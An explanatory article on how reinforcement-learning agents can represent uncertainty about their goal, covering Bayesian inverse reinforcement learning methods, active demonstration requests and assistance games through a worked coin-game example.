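# Explicit Reward Posteriors and Implicit Goals: Can an End-to-End Trained Policy Be Uncertain About What It Is For?

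## What is the difference between an explicit and an implicit goal?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Its designers choose the reward to stand for a goal. Some systems keep a description of that goal as a separate part, such as a formula that scores outcomes, or several candidate formulas with a probability for each. The goal of such a system is explicit, because an engineer can read and edit that part. Other systems consist of a single neural network that turns observations into actions, and training adjusts the network until it earns plenty of reward. The trained network may repeatedly head for the same thing, but its goal is implicit because it has no component that specifies what that thing is.

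The difference matters most when the goal is uncertain. Designers seldom manage to write down exactly what they want, and in 2019 the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposed that machines should start out uncertain about what people prefer and learn it from what people do. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) presents inferring goals from behaviour as one way to put that proposal into practice. A system with an explicit goal can be uncertain by assigning probabilities to several descriptions of the goal. It is much less clear what uncertainty would be in a network that contains no description of its goal, or whether that uncertainty could ever make the network stop and ask.

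### Rewards, policies and returns

The standard setting is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in some state s and takes an action a, and the next state follows with probabilities that depend only on s and a. A reward function R gives a number to each such step. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, use "goal" simply as another name for a reward function. The return is the sum of rewards over a whole run, with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less:

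G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now adds about 0.35 to the return.

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It is written π(a | h), the probability of action a given the history h of everything the agent has observed and done so far, or π(a | s) when the current state s contains all the relevant information. Training searches for a policy with a high expected return. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes two ways to do this. Model-free methods learn a policy without learning a model of the environment, while model-based methods learn a model and derive the policy from it.

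Many reward functions can express the same goal. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) compare rewards to sentences, where the numbers are the form and the meaning is the ranking of policies they produce. Doubling every reward leaves that ranking unchanged. Similarly, a runner who rewards herself for each improvement in her time and penalizes herself equally for each relapse changes the numbers but not her best plan for the marathon. Without the penalty, her best plan would be to improve and relapse forever. Abel and Ho also recount a 2021 theorem showing that some ways of sorting policies into acceptable and unacceptable match no reward function that depends only on the latest state. An agent that considers only reward functions of this type cannot give any weight to a goal that none of them expresses.

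### A goal that the agent stores

An agent with a reward posterior stores a probability for each candidate reward function. It begins with a prior, P(R), the probabilities before any evidence comes in. When data D arrive, for instance a record of what an expert did, Bayes' rule turns the prior into the posterior:

P(R | D) = P(D | R) P(R) / P(D)

P(D | R) is the probability of seeing these data if R were the true reward function. Candidate reward functions that make the data likely gain weight, and the others lose it.

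It is useful to keep a whole distribution over reward functions, and not just the best guess, because the evidence may not single out one answer. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir give the example of an expert who keeps choosing an action that leads to one of three states, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. A high reward in any one of the three would explain the choice. Bajgar and colleagues point out that several reward functions can explain the same behaviour equally well even in the limit of many demonstrations.

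Once the agent has the posterior as a variable, an engineer can print it and see what the agent takes its goal to be. New evidence updates it by the same rule, without retraining. A planner can use it to calculate the return of each possible course of action under each candidate reward function, weighting each return by that candidate's probability. Ramachandran and Amir note that storing rewards, and not just behaviour, also lets the agent compute a new policy for the same goal if the environment changes. Assistance games, in which a person and a machine share a reward function that only the person knows, build on this design.

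### A goal that exists only in the weights

An end-to-end trained policy has none of this. It is a network that computes π(a | h), and its parts are input observations, weights, activations, and output action probabilities. The designers use the reward to adjust the weights during training, and afterwards the network runs without it. If the network has a goal at all, it is the goal that best describes what the network does.

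Even if the behaviour is good, the missing variable can matter when the goal changes. In the forum post *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah compares two tic-tac-toe players. One searches through the possible moves and replies for the best move, and the other looks its move up in a giant table. They play identically in ordinary games. If the rules change so that three in a row loses, the searching player needs an edit only to the line that scores a finished game, while almost all of the table's entries have to be replaced.

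Psychologists run a similar test on animals. Abel and Ho describe a rat that has learned its way to water in a maze. The experimenter then moves the water. If the rat soon stops running to the old place, the experimenter takes this as evidence that it represents a goal. If it keeps running there, the behaviour looks like habit.

"Model-free" describes how a policy was trained, so a model-free policy may still do more than follow habits. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, describe PlaNet, a model-based agent that generates many action sequences, predicts where each one leads, and scores the predictions with a learned reward model. In PlaNet, one can point to the reward model as the part that holds the goal. Ngo and colleagues argue that a single network trained by model-free methods could learn to plan in a similar way, with outcomes,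 predictions and plans all represented in its weights and activations. They considered how far existing networks do this an important open question. One commenter under the forum post sees a smooth spectrum from habit to goal-directedness. His example is a program that gets out of mazes by always following the right-hand wall, which seems at least somewhat goal-directed even though it is hard to find a model in it.

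### Designs in between

Many real designs store part of the goal explicitly and leave the rest to the weights. A goal-conditioned policy takes the goal as an extra input, π(a | s, g). In the setup of *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017), each goal has its own reward function, and each training episode uses one randomly drawn goal throughout. An operator can read the goal from the input and change it, but how the network uses that input is still hidden. If training only paired the label "coin" with coins at the right-hand end of a level, the label may in effect stand for the right-hand end. The input also specifies a single goal, with no probabilities, so any uncertainty about the goal has to come from elsewhere.

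Policies with a learned belief state come closer to a reward posterior. Ideally, the agent keeps a belief b = p(M | h), a distribution over the tasks M it might be facing given its experience h, and chooses actions based on both the state and the belief. Each task includes a reward function, so the belief covers goals as well as the workings of the environment. *VariBASed* (2026) explains that this ideal is usually out of reach because tracking the belief exactly takes too much computation for most problems and requires known reward and transition probabilities and a sensible prior. The agent in *VariBAD* (2019) learns an approximation instead. One network reads the experience so far and outputs a distribution over a compressed description of the current task, which the policy takes as an input. The network and policy are trained together on many tasks from a fixed mix, a procedure called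 meta-training. The agent therefore has a variable that represents its uncertainty, but no designer chose what the variable's coordinates mean, and the agent's prior is in effect the mix of tasks it trained on.

Even the distinction between model-free and model-based training is less sharp than the definitions suggest. According to *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026), an agent with accurate value estimates for a rich enough set of goals implicitly encodes a unique model of how its environment works, even if it was not trained to learn one.

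### The coin and the right-hand end

The example here is a simplified version of CoinRun, a platform game that *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) uses to illustrate how two goals can fit the same training data. The agent starts in the middle of a level and runs left or right. The coin is at the right-hand end in every training level, but on the left in a test level. The two candidate goals are "reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand end", and only the designer knows which is correct. The level ends when the agent reaches either place. Serving the correct goal gives a reward of +1, and serving the wrong one gives −1. The agent can also ask the designer which goal is correct, which reduces the reward by 0.2 and always gets a true answer.

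| Action in the test level | Payoff if the goal is the coin | Payoff if the goal is the right-hand end |
|---|---|---|
| Run left to the coin | +1 | −1 |
| Run right to the end | −1 | +1 |
| Ask, then follow the answer | +0.8 | +0.8 |

In a training level the two payoff columns would be identical, since running right serves both goals. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call such a level non-distinguishing, meaning that every policy that is optimal for the unintended goal is also optimal for the intended one. Their remedy assumes that training can include distinguishing levels and that the reward in those levels is reliable. Neither assumption holds in the coin game, where the only level that distinguishes the two goals comes after training.

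### Whose uncertainty, and about what

Suppose we change the game so that the coin can be anywhere during training. Half the levels reward reaching the coin and half reward reaching the right-hand end, and a coloured flag partway along shows which. At the start of a new level, the agent has within-episode uncertainty, meaning that it is familiar with both goals but can't tell which one applies. Handling this uncertainty well earns reward, because an agent that ignores the flag will pursue the wrong goal in many training levels.

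In the original game the flag is gone and the coin never moves. What remains is uncertainty left by training, which is uncertainty about which goal the designer meant, among all those that fit the training data equally well. Bayes' rule shows how stubborn it is:

P(coin | D) / P(end | D) = [P(D | coin) / P(D | end)] × [P(coin) / P(end)]

Both goals make the training data equally likely, so the first factor on the right equals 1 and the posterior odds equal the prior odds. A million more training levels of the same sort would not change them. An agent with a reward posterior can at least represent that both goals remain possible, provided that its prior gave some weight to each.

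An observer's uncertainty about a policy's goal is different from uncertainty in the policy. A researcher who has watched a trained policy only in training levels cannot tell whether it pursues coins or the right-hand end, and she might reasonably put the odds at fifty-fifty. Yet the policy may be settled, with weights that send it right wherever the coin is. Watching one run in the test level would teach her a good deal without changing the policy. Conversely, an engineer who prints out an agent's reward posterior and finds it even knows exactly what the agent is uncertain about.

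Randomness in a policy's actions is different from uncertainty about its goal, though the two are easy to confuse because a policy outputs probabilities. An agent with two equally short paths to the coin may take each half the time without doubting that the coin is its goal. Researchers who infer goals from human behaviour rely on this distinction. Bajgar and colleagues, like most of the field, assume a Boltzmann-rational expert, whose reward function is fixed and who chooses better actions with exponentially higher probability but does not always choose the best one. Conversely, an agent that gives the two goals even odds may ask the designer every time it is in the test level, with no randomness in its behaviour. A policy that runs left or right at random there gets an average payoff of 0 whichever goal is right, and unless something else in it responds to the designer's answer, it will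 keep choosing at random after being told what to do.

### When uncertainty is usable

An agent's uncertainty about its goal is usable if it responds to evidence, distinguishes between goals that call for different actions, and changes what the agent does. These functional tests apply whether or not the agent stores a probability distribution over goals.

The agent's response to evidence is the easiest thing to check. If told that the goal is the coin, the agent should run left in the test level, and if told that the goal is the right-hand end, it should run right. An irrelevant remark, such as one about the weather, should make no difference. An explicit posterior can also fail this test. If its list of candidate goals leaves out the coin, the coin has a prior of zero, and under Bayes' rule no evidence can raise it.

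Separation rules out uncertainty that has no bearing on the choice. Suppose an agent gives equal probability to "the coin gives a reward of 1" and "the coin gives a reward of 7", and nothing else in the level gives any reward. Its distribution is as spread out as one over two rival goals, but in Abel and Ho's terms both candidates mean the same thing, and the agent should fetch the coin either way. A policy that asks for help whenever the background colour is new has a related defect. If the colour were new, it would ask even in a level where the coin lies at the right-hand end, where the answer could not matter. It would not ask in the test level if the colours there were familiar.

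An agent can be uncertain about its goal without that uncertainty changing its actions, so requiring such a change rules out some cases of real uncertainty. Ramachandran and Amir prove that if an agent must settle on a fixed policy now, the best one is the policy that is optimal for the average of the candidate reward functions. Suppose the odds are 60 to 40 in favour of the coin and the agent cannot ask which goal is right. Running left has an expected payoff of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 and running right has −0.2, so the agent runs left, as it would if it were certain the coin was the goal. Its uncertainty is real and correctly computed, but nobody watching could detect it. If the agent can ask, and asking is worth 0.8 whichever goal is right, the same odds make it stop and ask.

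## How does an agent compute a distribution over reward functions?

With only two candidate goals, an agent can apply Bayes' rule in a line of arithmetic. Most tasks allow infinitely many, and the agent also needs to work out how likely a demonstration would be under each. Ramachandran and Amir published the first procedure for this in 2007, called Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning. It starts from someone's behaviour and looks for reward functions that would explain it, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for good behaviour.

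In the original setting, the agent knows how its environment works, including the probability that each action leads to each next state. It lacks only the reward function. Its evidence is a list of pairs, each recording a state an expert was in and the action the expert took there.

### From an observed action to a probability

The designer begins by choosing a prior over reward functions. If they know nothing about the rewards, they can give every value between some minimum and maximum the same probability, independently for each state. Ramachandran and Amir recommend other priors when the designer knows more. A bell curve around zero suits tasks in which most states have negligible rewards, and a curve with peaks at both ends suits planning tasks, where a few goal states have high rewards and the rest have low ones. For a dungeon game, they used a prior that makes neighbouring states likely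 to have similar rewards, because a small change in the situation often doesn't affect its value. For instance, whether the door is locked no longer matters once the player has the treasure.

The agent then needs the probability of each observed action under each candidate reward function R. This is where the optimal Q-value comes in. Q\*(s, a; R) is the return the expert can expect from taking action a in state s and then behaving as well as possible under R. The Boltzmann-rational model turns these values into probabilities:

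P(a | s, R) = exp(β Q\*(s, a; R)) / Σ_b exp(β Q\*(s, b; R))

The sum runs over all actions b available in s, and β is the rationality coefficient. At β = 0 the expert chooses at random, and as β grows the expert takes the best action more reliably. The odds between any two actions depend only on β times the gap between their Q-values, so adding the same amount to every Q-value in a state does not change the probabilities.

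Ramachandran and Amir assume that the expert pursues the reward without experimenting and follows the same policy throughout. Given R, each action is then independent of the others, so the likelihood of the record is the product of the probabilities of its actions, and the record can have gaps. It can also include mistakes, because an action that is poor under a reward function lowers that function's probability without ruling it out.

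*Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) cites several earlier studies in which the formula predicted human actions well or let a machine learn accurately from human demonstrations. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) caution in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that human demonstrations are rarely perfectly optimal or Boltzmann-rational. Most methods also take β as known, so someone has to guess how reliable the expert is before the agent sees any evidence.

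### Updating the belief in the coin game

In the test level of the coin game, the correct place gives a reward of +1 and the wrong one −1, a gap of 2. For the demonstrator, it is simpler to score the correct place 1 and anything else 0, which makes the gap 1, and to set β to 2. Only the product of β and the gap matters, so in the test level this demonstrator behaves the same as one with β = 1 on the original scale.

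Suppose the designer plays the test level and runs left to the coin. If the coin is the goal, the designer does this with probability e² / (e² + 1), or about 0.88. If the right-hand end is the goal, the designer runs left only by mistake, with probability 1 / (e² + 1), or about 0.12. The agent therefore multiplies its prior odds that the coin is the goal by the ratio of these probabilities, which is e², or about 7.4.

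| Evidence so far | Odds of coin to right-hand end | Probability that the goal is the coin |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 1 | 0.50 |
| Any number of runs to the right in training levels | 1 to 1 | 0.50 |
| One run left to the coin in the test level | 7.4 to 1 | 0.88 |
| Two runs left to the coin in the test level | 54.6 to 1 | 0.98 |

Runs in training levels change nothing, as before, because the designer runs right with probability 0.88 under either goal.

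Both the prior and β affect how fast the belief changes. An agent that started with a probability of 0.1 for the coin would reach 0.45 after one run to the left and 0.86 after two. If the agent assumed the designer was much less reliable, with β = 0.5, one run to the left would raise an even prior only to 0.62. If the designer ran left once and right once in the test level, the agent would end up back at its prior.

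### Why every sample needs a plan

With two candidates the agent can score both and compare. In a grid of 64 squares where every square has its own reward, a candidate reward function is a point in a 64-dimensional space, and computing P(D), the denominator in Bayes' rule, would require adding up the likelihood over that whole space. Markov chain Monte Carlo gets around this with a random walk that visits each point in proportion to its posterior probability. Ramachandran and Amir's version, PolicyWalk, goes like this:

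1. Pick a random reward function and find the best policy for it.
2. Pick a neighbour at random, meaning a reward function that differs slightly from the current one.
3. Multiply prior by likelihood for both, and divide the neighbour's result by the current one's.
4. Move to the neighbour if the ratio is 1 or more, and otherwise move with a probability equal to the ratio.
5. Repeat from step 2, keeping a record of the reward functions visited.

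P(D) is the same for both reward functions, so it cancels out of the ratio. After enough steps, the fraction of recorded reward functions that give more reward for the coin than for the right-hand end approximates the probability that the coin is rewarded more.

Step 3 takes the most computation because the likelihood contains Q\*, the value of an action followed by the best possible behaviour under that particular reward function. To find how likely the expert's first step was, the agent has to work out what an ideal expert would do for the rest of the run, which is itself a reinforcement learning problem. This is easy to miss in the coin game, where one choice determines the outcome, but in a maze the value of turning left at the entrance depends on every turn after it.

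PolicyWalk saves some computation by storing the best policy for the current reward function. While that policy remains the best, Q-values are a linear function of the rewards. If another action is better under the neighbouring reward function, the new best policy usually differs only a little from the old one, and a few adjustments are enough to find it.

Ramachandran and Amir also proved that, with a uniform prior over N states, the number of steps needed grows only with the square of N if the largest allowed reward shrinks in proportion to 1/N. They regard this condition as harmless because the rewards can be scaled back up afterwards, but it seems restrictive. The likelihood multiplies rewards by β, so shrinking them with β fixed amounts to assuming that experts in large environments act almost at random. Raising β to compensate brings back a factor that grows exponentially with N.

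For large tasks, the planning step takes too long in any case. Chan and van der Schaar (2021) point out in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that training a standard deep reinforcement learning agent can take hours, and the sampler would have to do this thousands of times.

### Cutting the cost

Instead of sampling, Chan and van der Schaar's own method, AVRIL, assumes that the posterior has a simple shape, a bell curve for the reward of each state, and trains a neural network to output the centre and width of each curve. A second network learns Q-values that make the expert's actions likely. A penalty keeps the rewards implied by the Q-values reasonably probable under the bell curves. Both networks train together in a single run without planning, using only recorded data. Chan and van der Schaar applied AVRIL to real medical records, a setting where trying out half-trained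 policies on patients would be unethical.

AVRIL's second network holds only one set of Q-values, which ties every candidate reward function to a single way of behaving and makes the posterior too narrow. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, 2024) tested AVRIL on a nine-square grid with a goal worth 10 and a hazard worth −30. For some squares, AVRIL's posterior was several times narrower than the correct one, and it assigned extremely low probability to the true rewards of both the goal and the hazard.

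They proposed running the calculation backwards. Finding Q-values from rewards requires planning, but finding rewards from Q-values takes only one line:

R(s, a) = Q\*(s, a) − γ × (expected Q\* of the best action in the next state)

For instance, if an action is worth 0.9, the best action in the next state is worth 1 and γ is 0.9, the reward for this step must be 0.9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0. ValueWalk therefore samples sets of Q-values. For each set, it computes the rewards, evaluates them under the prior, and uses the Q-values directly in the likelihood. On the nine-square grid, it produced the same posterior as PolicyWalk and took 0.20 seconds per effectively independent sample, compared with 0.86 for PolicyWalk. On a grid with 144 squares, ValueWalk took 0.77 seconds and PolicyWalk took 246. ValueWalk is still slow on larger problems. On three simulated control tasks with continuous states, such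 as landing a spacecraft, it took between 2 and 19 hours, while AVRIL took between 1 and 5 minutes.

Bajgar and colleagues (2026) combine the two ideas. Like AVRIL, their method, QVIRL, fits bell curves, but it puts them on the Q-values and also models how the Q-values vary together. It then converts the result into a distribution over rewards through the same equation. They compared it with AVRIL on 100 random grids of 64 squares, giving the agent five short demonstrations with β = 2 on each grid. A well-calibrated 90% interval should contain the true reward about 90% of the time. QVIRL's intervals contained it for 90% of squares, ValueWalk's for 89% and AVRIL's for 52%.

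QVIRL also learned from raw screen images in two Atari games, which no earlier Bayesian method had been shown to do. It scored about as well as a strong imitation method that produces no posterior, with 19.7 points against 20.0 in Pong and 701 against 740 in Space Invaders. These games are too large for any sampler to provide a correct posterior for comparison, so the direct evidence that QVIRL's uncertainty is accurate comes from small grids. For Atari, the paper shows only that QVIRL predicted unseen expert actions better than the alternatives.

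### Width that no demonstration removes

Faster computation gets the agent to the right posterior sooner, but that posterior may still be wide. Skalse and colleagues prove that even if an agent had unlimited demonstrations and knew a Boltzmann-rational expert's policy completely, it could not rule out reward functions that differ from the expert's by potential shaping, redistribution over outcomes, or both.

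Potential shaping rewards the agent for entering a place and penalizes it for leaving. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the coin game gives a reward of 4.5 for reaching a halfway post and a penalty of 5 for moving on from it. The penalty comes one step later, so discounting reduces it to 4.5 and the two cancel. If each step spent waiting at the post also carries a penalty of 0.5, the shaping favors no route over another. An expert under these rewards behaves exactly like one rewarded only for the coin.

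Redistribution applies where chance decides the outcome of an action. Suppose opening a box leads to a red room or a blue room with equal probability. A reward of 1 for either room has the same average as a reward of 2 for red and 0 for blue, so both lead to the same behaviour. Redistribution is impossible if the reward can depend only on the state and the action, not on the outcome.

Demonstrations are also limited because they show the expert's choices only in states the expert can reach, so they do not constrain the rewards of unreachable transitions. An agent that sees demonstrations only in the coin game's training levels has this problem, because no run in those levels can end at a coin on the left.

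Potential shaping never changes which policies are best, in any environment, so an agent can be completely unsure about it and still know what to do. Uncertainty about redistribution is harmless only while the environment stays the same. If the box now leads to the red room one time in ten, opening it is worth 1 on average under one of the two reward functions and 0.2 under the other, and no demonstration with the old box could have distinguished them. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, wherever the transition probabilities change, a reward function that fits the old demonstrations perfectly can imply any average reward. They suggest collecting data in several different environments, as one run in the test level of the coin game does.

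### When the average goal is not the expert's goal

A planner often needs one reward function, and the usual choice is the average of the samples. Ramachandran and Amir's theorem about choosing a fixed policy supports using the average, but Choi and Kim warn in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that it can produce behaviour unlike the expert's.

Choi and Kim's example has five states in a row. One action moves right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4, and the other always returns to the left end. The right end gives a reward of 1, the left end 0.1, and the rest 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, the best policy is to try to move right from every state, and the expert demonstrates this in all five. The agent has to infer only the rewards of the two ends. Yet even with a prior centred on the true values, the best policy for the posterior average reward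 stays at the left end once it gets there. With a uniform prior, it also returns to the left end from the second state.

This happens because the average includes every reward function between 0 and 1, including the many under which the expert's actions were mistakes. A handful of demonstrations makes those functions less likely but doesn't rule them out. Choi and Kim propose using the most probable reward function instead, known as the MAP estimate. In the example, it gives the expert's policy. In their grid experiments with the same likelihood, the MAP estimate led to a smaller loss than the average in seven of the eight comparisons.

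The theorem and the example are compatible because they use different standards of success. If the agent's model of the expert is right, some of the behavior it saw may really have been error, and planning for the average reward function is the best choice. If the purpose is to do what the expert does, the MAP estimate is safer. Ramachandran and Amir argued against the MAP estimate because a posterior over rewards typically has several separate peaks, and the highest one can be a poor summary of the rest. If the posterior gives 51% to the coin and 49% to the right-hand end, the MAP estimate is the coin and doesn't show how close the two were, so an agent that will act on its uncertainty has to keep the posterior samples.

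### Choosing which demonstrations to request

An agent with a posterior can also request the demonstrations it needs most, which helps because expert time is scarce and people cannot easily tell what a machine has failed to understand. Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019), in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a person who puts a vase in the centre of a table. The rule might be that the vase belongs in the centre, anywhere on the table, or above a cup. A person who knows the rule may never think to demonstrate a case that distinguishes between these possibilities.

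An agent can request demonstrations from the states where it is least able to predict the expert's next action. This can fail when the expert has no preference between actions. If an expert picks at random between two equally short paths to the coin, its next action stays unpredictable however many runs the agent watches. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) shows this problem in an earlier method of this kind. In the paper's test grid, that method can keep requesting demonstrations from a "jail" square that nobody can leave, and learn nothing.

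Brown and colleagues' agent instead chooses its queries by risk. For each possible starting state, it computes how much its current best policy would lose under each sampled reward function. It then finds the 95% value at risk, the loss that only 5% of the samples exceed, and asks for help in the state where this value is highest. It stops asking when the highest value falls below a threshold.

In the coin game, running right in a training level loses nothing under either goal, so the agent has no reason to ask. In the test level, its posterior gives a 50% probability of losing 1 whichever way it runs, so it asks, and the designer runs left. The probability that the goal is the right-hand end is now 0.12, which is still above 5%, so the value at risk is still 1 and the agent asks again. After the designer runs left a second time, that probability is below 0.02, the value at risk drops to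 0, and the agent stops asking. This rule does not weigh the benefit of a question against the burden of asking it.

Brown and colleagues found that their risk rule reduced losses faster than asking where the expert's action was most uncertain. In their tests, a method that estimates how much each answer would reveal learned more per question, but took about 866 seconds to choose a question, against 0.01 for the risk rule. The 2025 paper also notes that the risk rule can miss the cause of a large loss by asking about the starting state when the bad choice comes several steps later.

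PAC-EIG, the rule that Bajgar, Gould and colleagues propose, requests a demonstration from the starting point expected to reveal most about whether the agent's intended action in each state is right, nearly right or wrong. The paper bounds the expected number of demonstrations needed for the agent's policy to be, with a chosen probability, within a chosen distance of the best possible return. This is the first such guarantee for experts who make mistakes. The proof covers finite environments whose workings the agent already knows. The probability is the agent's own posterior probability, so the guarantee depends on the prior and β being sensible.

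An agent also needs a good posterior to choose which demonstrations to request. When Bajgar and colleagues let agents request up to 30 demonstrations on random grids, QVIRL learned nearly as much per demonstration as ValueWalk, which takes much longer to run. AVRIL, which has an overconfident posterior, stopped improving after about ten demonstrations.

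## How does a reward posterior lead an agent to ask, defer or act cautiously?

An agent that uses a risk threshold to decide when to request demonstrations needs a separate rule for doing its task. In an assistance game, the agent uses one rule for both. It scores a question, like any other action, by the reward it leads to. CHAI (2020), Russell's research centre at Berkeley, claims that machines built on this principle behave cautiously, defer to people and let people switch them off, and that they are provably beneficial "under some conditions". Given certain assumptions about the person, asking and deferring do follow from ordinary planning over a reward posterior. Caution in unfamiliar situations follows only if the agent expects to learn more later. Otherwise the designer has to build it into the planner.

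### Two players with one reward function

In an assistance game, only the person knows the reward function that she and the machine share. Fern and colleagues studied a special case in 2014, in which the person's goal is a hidden part of the environment's state. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defined the general game, which has these parts:

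- a set of states s
- a set of actions a_H for the person and a set of actions a_R for the machine
- the probability T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R) of each next state
- a set Θ of reward parameters θ, each of which specifies a reward function R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)
- a probability distribution P₀(s, θ) over starting states and reward parameters
- a discount factor γ

Each game starts with a random draw of s and θ from P₀. Both players know P₀, but only the person sees θ. At each step, both players see the state, choose their actions, receive the same reward and see what the other did. The person's policy can depend on θ, while the machine's can depend only on what it has observed. The best pair of policies has the highest expected return under P₀.

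The coin game fits this form. Θ contains two parameters, "coin" and "right-hand end", P₀ gives each a probability, and the designer's actions include answering a question.

In the game, the robot shares the person's reward function, meaning that its objective is always her reward. This is different from copying the function and wanting the same things for itself. People's behaviour in the morning often shows that they want coffee, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that nobody wants a robot to conclude that it should have coffee too. Because the robot's objective is the person's reward, evidence that she wants coffee is a reason to bring her some.

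### Turning the game into a problem for one agent

If the machine assumes that the person follows a fixed policy, π_H(a_H | s, θ), it can treat the game as a single-agent decision problem. Her actions then become events in the environment, with probabilities that depend on θ. The result is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a decision problem in which the agent has to infer a hidden part of the state. The full state is the pair (s, θ), and the machine observes s but not θ, which never changes. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) call this an assistance POMDP in *AssistanceZero*, and they credit Shah and colleagues (2020) with showing that solving it gives the machine's best response to that person.

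The machine keeps a belief b(θ), which is its reward posterior, and updates it whenever the person acts:

b′(θ) ∝ b(θ) × π_H(a_H | s, θ)

This is the calculation from Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, with π_H supplying the likelihood. What is new is that the agent makes its plans knowing that the update will happen. The value of being in state s with belief b is

V(s, b) = max over actions a of [expected reward now + γ × expected V(s′, b′)]

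The expected immediate reward is an average over θ, weighted by b. The last term averages over the person's possible responses and the possible next states, so it includes any improvement in later decisions that her response makes possible. Asking a question lowers the immediate reward but can raise the last term by more. A correction changes b′ in the same way as a demonstration. The designer therefore doesn't need separate instructions to "ask when unsure" or "learn from corrections".

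Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also reduced the full game to a POMDP without fixing the person's policy. They imagined a coordinator who tells the machine what to do and tells the person what to do under each possible value of θ. To play optimally, the machine needs to consider only the current state and its own belief, and the person needs to consider only those and θ. But the coordinator can have a great many options. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives the number as the person's action count raised to the power of the number of possible values of θ, times the machine's action count. If each player has three actions, the coordinator has 27 options when θ has two possible values and 177,147 when it has ten.

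Later methods reduced this computation, but *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) still describes planning over beliefs as intractable for a machine that must act in real time. It gives an exact solution for a class of games in which a single step can remove the machine's uncertainty. The coin game has this feature, since one question reveals the goal.

### Why the person's policy matters

An agent that fixes π_H in advance may pick the wrong one, because a person who knows that a machine is learning from her has a reason to act differently. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then a robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ, and the robot starts with a uniform prior over θ.

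Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. Two staples are worth 1.02 to her, and one of each is worth 1. If she makes two staples, the robot infers a clear preference and makes 90 staples, which are worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, which are worth 50. In the best joint solution she makes one of each, giving up 0.02 on her own turn to gain 4.1 on the robot's.

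Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes an expert who acts as if no one were watching. A robot that assumed this would take her mixed pair as evidence that she values both items almost exactly equally. The mistake is harmless here because making 50 of each is the right choice anyway. But in general, the robot's beliefs are only as accurate as its model of why she acts as she does.

### Learning a reward first and optimizing it afterwards

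Many systems first infer a reward function from people's behaviour or judgements, and then optimize it. Shah and colleagues argued that assistance is better than this two-stage approach in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), a talk at the machine learning conference NeurIPS.

If the machine acts alone after the learning stage, it receives no more evidence about the reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that Ramachandran and Amir's theorem then applies, so the machine does best by planning for the average reward function. However wide its posterior is, it has no reason to ask, because it has no way to use an answer.

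Suppose the coin is the goal with probability 0.6 in the coin game's test level, and the designer is away but will announce the goal in ten steps. An agent that has finished learning runs left, for an expected return of 0.2. An agent that plans for the announcement can wait in the middle and then run the right way. With γ = 0.9, and ignoring the time the run takes, waiting has an expected return of 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. Running left at once is better only if the probability of the coin is above about 0.67.

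*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) analyses games of this kind, in which the agent learns the true reward function after some delay and can't learn anything about it before then. The paper shows that the best policy balances expected reward against the ability to optimize a range of possible reward functions later. Such an agent avoids irreversible actions, such as breaking a vase, even if its best guess is that nobody cares about the vase. This caution comes from maximizing expected reward alone, and it depends on the agent expecting to learn more.

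Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way to train chatbots, also separates learning from acting. People judge responses, a reward model learns to predict their judgements, and the chatbot trains to score well on that model. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that because this method rewards single responses that people rate highly, it discourages the chatbot from asking clarifying questions or hedging.

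### Asking when the answer is worth its cost

How much an agent should pay for an answer depends on the value of information, which is how much better it expects to decide after learning something, compared with deciding now. In the coin game, let p be the probability of the likelier goal. Acting now earns +1 with probability p and −1 otherwise, so it is worth

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

Acting after a true answer is worth 1. The value of information is the gain over acting without asking, 2(1 − p). Asking reduces the reward by 0.2, so the agent should ask when 2(1 − p) is greater than 0.2, or when p is below 0.9.

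With even odds, an answer would raise the agent's expected reward by 1, so it asks. After watching the designer run left once in the test level, the agent gives the coin a probability of 0.88. Acting is now worth 0.76 and asking 0.8, so it still asks. After a second run, the probability is 0.98 and acting is worth 0.96, so the agent runs left without asking. Under Brown and colleagues' risk rule, the agent would make the same choices at these probabilities, but it would also ask at 0.92, because an 8% chance of error exceeds the rule's 5% limit. At 0.92, an answer would raise the expected reward by only 0.16, less than the 0.2 penalty for asking.

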